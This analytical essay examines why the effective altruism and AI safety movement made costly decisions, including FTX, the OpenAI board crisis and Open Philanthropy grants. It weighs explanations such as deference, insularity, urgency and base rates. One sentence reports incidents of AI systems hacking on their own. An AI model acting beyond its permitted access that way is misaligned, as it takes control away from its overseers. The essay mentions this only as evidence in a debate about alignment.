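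This conclusion is a problem for the broad form of the deference explanation. If people in the movement trusted powerful men too readily, Toner and McCauley should have trusted Altman. A narrower form, in which members defer mainly to people they regard as their own, fits better. Bankman-Fried had been an effective altruist since university. Altman never claimed to be one, and a commenter on *Don't panic*, a forum post about the two men, thought that no well-informed effective altruist had considered him especially trustworthy in recent years. Someone on that page also complained that many members spent weeks or months after FTX failed making excuses not to call Bankman-Fried a liar. If the complaint is accurate, those members were acting out of loyalty as well as copying one another, because an information cascade should have broken as soon as the fraud became public.

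But even the narrower form doesn't fit everyone. Ngo trusted Altman, who was then his employer, and Sutskever, who had no comparable ties to the movement, relied on Murati, a colleague. Membership of the movement had little to do with their trust in either case.

The contrast between too much trust and too little is weaker than it sounds, because mostly different people made the two decisions. MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky had no vote on removing Altman, and of the directors who did, only McCauley had been a trustee at Effective Ventures. It is also unclear that the directors trusted Altman too little. They may have judged his honesty correctly but misjudged what they could do about it. Murati testified that he had sometimes deceived her, though she still wanted him to stay.

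In both cases, nobody held an impartial inquiry between the accusation and the decision. In 2019 MacAskill reportedly did part of CEA's investigation of his friend's firm, and in 2023 nobody outside OpenAI's board checked the claims in Sutskever's memo. This supports the forum writer's emphasis on governance. The reasons probably differed, though. An inquiry into Bankman-Fried would have threatened a growing source of money, while an inquiry into Altman might have warned him. "Poor governance" also mostly describes the problem without explaining it. The writer admitted not knowing why the decisions were bad, and suggested causes ranging from unclear responsibilities to conflicts of interest and a lack of intellectual diversity.

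The essayist Scott Alexander, himself an effective altruist, drew a different lesson from the same contrast. In *Against learning from dramatic events*, he wrote that after FTX, people told the movement to call out a deceptive chief executive quickly, even without conclusive proof, and to have strong boards. After the OpenAI affair, they told it not to accuse a chief executive without such proof and warned that overly strong boards are dangerous. He concluded that people should change their views only a little after any single event, or they will swing from one error to its opposite. One forum reader agreed with his general point but called his list a strawman of the criticism the movement had received.

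Some of these lessons conflict less than Alexander suggests. A board can act early without acting rashly, because suspicion is enough to justify an inquiry and only a dismissal needs solid evidence. Alexander also contrasts the advice on publicity after FTX, which was to keep quiet until a good lawyer approves a statement, with the advice after OpenAI, which was to explain oneself at once. But Effective Ventures kept quiet on legal advice, and its chief executive later thought the policy had seriously damaged people's understanding of what happened. OpenAI's directors also said little and lost the argument. Both experiences count against long silence. Alexander is right that one outcome is a poor guide to how often something goes wrong, but an event can still reveal an existing weakness, such as a charity having no rule that new trustees must disclose their conflicts.

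Journalists looked for the common factor in the movement. Fortune (2023) connected FTX and OpenAI through effective altruism, though it called the OpenAI link more complicated and counted "at least two" directors with ties to the movement. Semafor counted three of the six directors, according to Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, and wrote that effective altruists seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". Even by Semafor's count, those directors could not have removed Altman without Sutskever. Shared ties to effective altruism are weak evidence of a shared cause unless someone can explain how those ties affected what people did.

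### How the causes combine

Urgency could contribute to weak governance in two ways. A group may skip its checks because it sincerely believes it has no time, or because it dislikes them and uses the deadline as an excuse. These look alike from outside because the group cites the deadline in both cases. But a sincere group should hurry consistently, so a charity that has no time for an audit but holds a week-long retreat is probably making excuses. A group that sincerely gave up audits because it thought AI was three years away should also bring them back when it decides AI is fifteen years away.

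There is little evidence of either in the five cases. The Future Fund's team said they wanted to move money quickly and test new methods, and Sutskever said that speaking to the people in his memo hadn't occurred to him. Kaplan came closest to giving urgency as a reason when he said in 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly for one company to bind itself, but he also cited competitors. Ngo describes a vaguer influence, in which people feel that they must save the world or have an impact soon, and fear of failing narrows what they are willing to consider. If he is right, urgency could affect many decisions without anybody mentioning a date, and it would be very hard to detect.

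The link from insularity to the other causes is easier to demonstrate, because part of it can be calculated. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum essay written when the field was smaller, compared an estimated 300 full-time technical safety researchers with the 30,000 people who attended one machine learning conference in 2021. If, for illustration, every researcher has 60 friends, former colleagues and housemates in the field, then in a field of 300 an expert picked at random has a 20% chance of a tie to any given applicant, and the chance that three such experts all have no ties to the applicant is only about 51%. In a field of 30,000, each expert's chance of a tie is 0.2%, so all three will almost certainly have none.

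A funder of AI safety in 2017 would have faced many conflicts of interest even if its staff had wanted none. It also had few people to consult, which made it more likely to defer to them. These conditions excuse some of the ties around the OpenAI grant, but not the lack of a reviewer from outside the field, who could have questioned the terms without knowing anything about neural networks.

Conflicts of interest can also keep a group insular, because someone whose income depends on an arrangement has little reason to invite outsiders to examine it. Knowing about the problem does little to prevent it. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo wrote that rationalists and effective altruists dislike thinking about how incentives and power distort their judgment. Although he often writes about this failing, he said he had accepted an offer from Resolution, a research organisation, without thinking carefully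 enough about how joining might do harm.

### Wei Dai's objection

Perhaps these mistakes don't need a special explanation. Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer and longtime LessWrong writer, replied to Ngo's retrospective that people in general are very bad at strategy and philosophy, and that Ngo had given this too little weight.

His main example was MIRI, which Ngo treats far more kindly than Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky dismissed MIRI's arguments for eight years, but Ngo mostly blames him for giving most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money to prestigious institutions after he accepted the arguments. Dai pointed out that for about as long as Karnofsky was dismissing them, MIRI itself planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. If Open Philanthropy had given MIRI much more in 2016, as Ngo thinks it should have, the money would have paid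 for that plan.

Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai cited MIRI's statements from around 2013, and said he couldn't remember MIRI clearly retracting them until much later. He also cited a former employee's report that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards general AI. But he conceded that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited system, built to perform one decisive task. This evidence is suggestive, and some of it is second-hand.

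Ngo's better reply was that MIRI's plan could fail without doing much harm. Its first step was to solve a set of theoretical problems, so if the plan was foolish, it would probably just waste some salaries. Backing a company that spends heavily on systems nobody understands can do much more harm if it goes wrong. Dai's claim doesn't account for the fact that when two groups are equally bad at strategy, the one that chooses cheap, reversible steps will do far less damage.

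Ngo also complained that the objection came close to an argument for doubting everything. Dai answered that his scepticism had been useful, because it led him to criticise MIRI's plans when most of LessWrong supported them, and to decline to invest in Anthropic when few others declined. Both examples count in his favour, but judging the method would also require knowing how many good plans he has rejected.

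Dai's claim is probably true, and a useful correction to critics who assume that normal people would have done well. Nobody had an established method for preventing a disaster from a technology that didn't exist yet. Another reader made a related point about self-deception, that many religions and political movements also treat their own goodness as a reason to acquire more power. But a weakness common to all people can't explain why the movement's mistakes mostly sped AI up, as Ngo complains they did. If the movement were merely bad at strategy, some of its mistakes should have slowed AI down by accident.

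### Were capabilities simply easier to advance?

One reader's reply to Ngo explains the direction of the mistakes too. The reader thought capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI systems were weak, so there may have been no feasible way to reach a better balance. The reader also expected warnings about powerful AI to set off a race, partly because some people would hope to win it and use their influence for safety later.

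Safety research could end up mainly advancing AI capabilities without bias or bad faith. Suppose 100 researchers each produce one idea that makes AI safer, and ten of those ideas also make it more useful. Companies assign thousands of engineers to those ten ideas and nobody to the other ninety. Ten years later, the researchers' largest effect is on capabilities, although each of them chose a reasonable project.

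Staffing figures suggest that a useful idea would attract many more people than a merely safe one. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives a rough guess of at least 100,000 machine learning researchers, or about 300 for each safety researcher. Even at OpenAI, it lists about seven people on the scalable alignment team, in a company of about 400. These figures are old, and they don't measure how hard each problem was.

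People still disagree about whether alignment is the harder problem. In 2026 Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quoted Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. Some researchers now find alignment easier than they expected because they can fail many times and try again. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but too slowly to match the higher stakes. Ngo thinks optimism about technical safety looks strange after this year's incidents of AI systems hacking on their own. On either view, some alignment was achievable, which weakens the claim that the movement had no productive safety work to do.

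The explanation also fits accidental effects better than deliberate ones. It may account for human feedback turning out to be useful in products. It doesn't account for the decisions to scale up GPT-3 or to found another company, because the people who made them knew they were building more capable systems. Kulveit's group in Prague showed that restraint was possible when it noticed improvements and published nothing about them.

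Coordinated restraint would have been harder. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists six political struggles at OpenAI, from Musk's departure to the later campaign against turning it into a fully for-profit company, and concludes that people concerned with safety won only the first and the last. It also argues that a pact between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic probably wouldn't have held. By July 2024, a model that Meta gave away was one point behind Anthropic's best on a capabilities index kept by the research group Epoch AI. A year later, xAI's Grok 4 had matched OpenAI's o3. These figures are good evidence that three companies couldn't have controlled the pace by 2024, but little evidence about 2020, when far fewer organisations could train such models.

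Another of Ngo's readers asked what the balance between alignment and capabilities would have been if nobody had publicly worked on alignment. Without an answer, nobody can say how much of the actual balance is due to the movement. A critic can still fault a particular choice if a specific, feasible alternative existed at the time.

### How often charities and start-ups go wrong

A movement that depends on rich founders should expect some of them to disgrace it. *Rates of criminality amongst Giving Pledge signatories* examines people who signed a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth. It reports that 25% had faced accusations of financial misconduct and 10% had been "convicted". A lawyer objected strongly that the second figure included civil judgments, which aren't convictions and need less proof. About 4% had spent at least a day in prison, which the lawyer thought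 was no higher than the rate for Americans in general. The figures leave out Bankman-Fried, the most notorious case, because the pledge's organisers had removed him from their list.

The same author had earlier estimated that 1–2% of companies backed by Y Combinator and worth over $100 million had faced serious allegations of fraud. That rate is lower partly because those founders are younger and have had less time to get into trouble.

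A commenter proposed measuring the risk per donor per year instead. If 10% of a charity's major donors have had a scandal and they have been rich for 20 years on average, the risk is 0.5% a year for each donor. The commenter thought the risk for EA's largest donors might be about ten times as high as for charities in general. Bankman-Fried and Ben Delo, a co-founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX, had both been very rich for only a few years before their convictions. Delo's offence was failing to maintain controls against money laundering, not theft, and he later received a presidential pardon. The commenter acknowledged that two people are too few to establish a rate.

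The risk adds up quickly, however. If each donor has a 0.5% chance of a scandal each year, a movement with five major donors has about a 22% chance of at least one in ten years (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). At 5% a year, the chance is 92%. So a scandal was unsurprising, and it could have happened to leaders with no unusual character flaws. But this also strengthens the complaint about governance, because reserves and background checks are meant for foreseeable risks. Effective Ventures partly drew this conclusion afterwards. *EV updates*, which announced the organisation's settlement with the FTX estate and its break-up, argued that decentralisation would make the movement more resilient despite its drawbacks.

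Trouble on boards is common too. In a 2015 survey of nonprofit directors by David Larcker and colleagues at Stanford, 69% said their organisation had faced at least one serious governance problem in the previous ten years, though this broad category included missed fundraising targets. Noam Wasserman, who studied 212 American start-ups, found that half the founders were no longer chief executive after three years. On these figures, the OpenAI board's falling-out with Altman was ordinary. Boards much less commonly dismiss a chief executive and take him back within five days, though nobody seems to have counted how often that happens.

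Base rates also affect what an investigation is likely to find. In the discussion of *Quick update on leaving the board of EV*, Kagan's statement about her resignation, one commenter expected a full inquiry into the movement's dealings with FTX to be "boring". That may well be right, since the inquiry might find only that busy people half-remembered an old complaint and didn't follow it up, which is common. But base rates don't account for the leaders' unusual position of having heard several such complaints directly from Bankman-Fried's former colleagues.

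### The decisions that went well

All five cases are included because critics think they went wrong. This makes it hard to learn from them what causes failure, since the same conditions may have been just as common in cases that went well.

A critic who studies only a movement's failures can't tell whether insularity made them more likely. Suppose a movement made 100 important decisions, ten of which failed, and a closed circle of friends made eight of those ten. If the friends also made 72 of the 90 successful decisions, they were responsible for 80% of both the failures and the successes, and insularity made no difference. If they made only 40 of the successful ones, their failure rate was 8 in 48, or 17%, against 2 in 52, or 4%, for everyone else.

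In 2016 Karnofsky made AI a priority for Open Philanthropy when most experts ignored the subject, relying on his close friends' views of how soon advanced AI might arrive. Many people who dislike the OpenAI grant think this earlier decision was one of the best the funder ever made, though it came from the same circle and had the same lack of outside support. Insularity may even have helped, because a committee of distinguished outsiders would probably have told him to wait.

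Effective altruists have pointed to other successes. *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (Pablo, 2023) shares an essay in which Alexander listed the movement's achievements, including some 200,000 lives saved. One reader replied that the good deeds were real but didn't show that the movement had been good for the world overall, particularly since many of its most involved members consider AI and other global catastrophes more important than anything else. The reply is sound as a judgment of the movement's total effect, but the successes still matter for explaining mistakes, because any proposed cause of failure must be less common among the successes than among the failures.

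The choice of failures also introduces a bias. A forum reader noticed that the complaints McLean collected from AI safety experts fell into two halves, each apparently aimed at the other. Some experts wanted the movement to be less theoretical, insular and extreme, while others wanted it to be more independent of the AI companies and more active in policy. The five cases lean towards the second group's concerns, since three of them involve OpenAI or its competitors. Someone who thought the worst mistake was campaigning for a pause would choose different cases, and might well find more urgency in them.

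Selection does less harm to evidence from inside a case. Sutskever's admission that he didn't call the people named in his memo would show how the board reached its decision even if the dismissal had succeeded. But the five cases can't establish whether boards like his fail more often than others. To make that kind of comparison for grants, a researcher could take every Open Philanthropy grant above $5 million from 2015 to 2020 and record the personal ties and outside reviews before looking at the results. Several experts who didn't know about the ties could then judge how each grant turned out. They would also have to judge whether the decision to make it was reasonable, because a funder that deliberately makes high-risk grants should expect most of them to fail.
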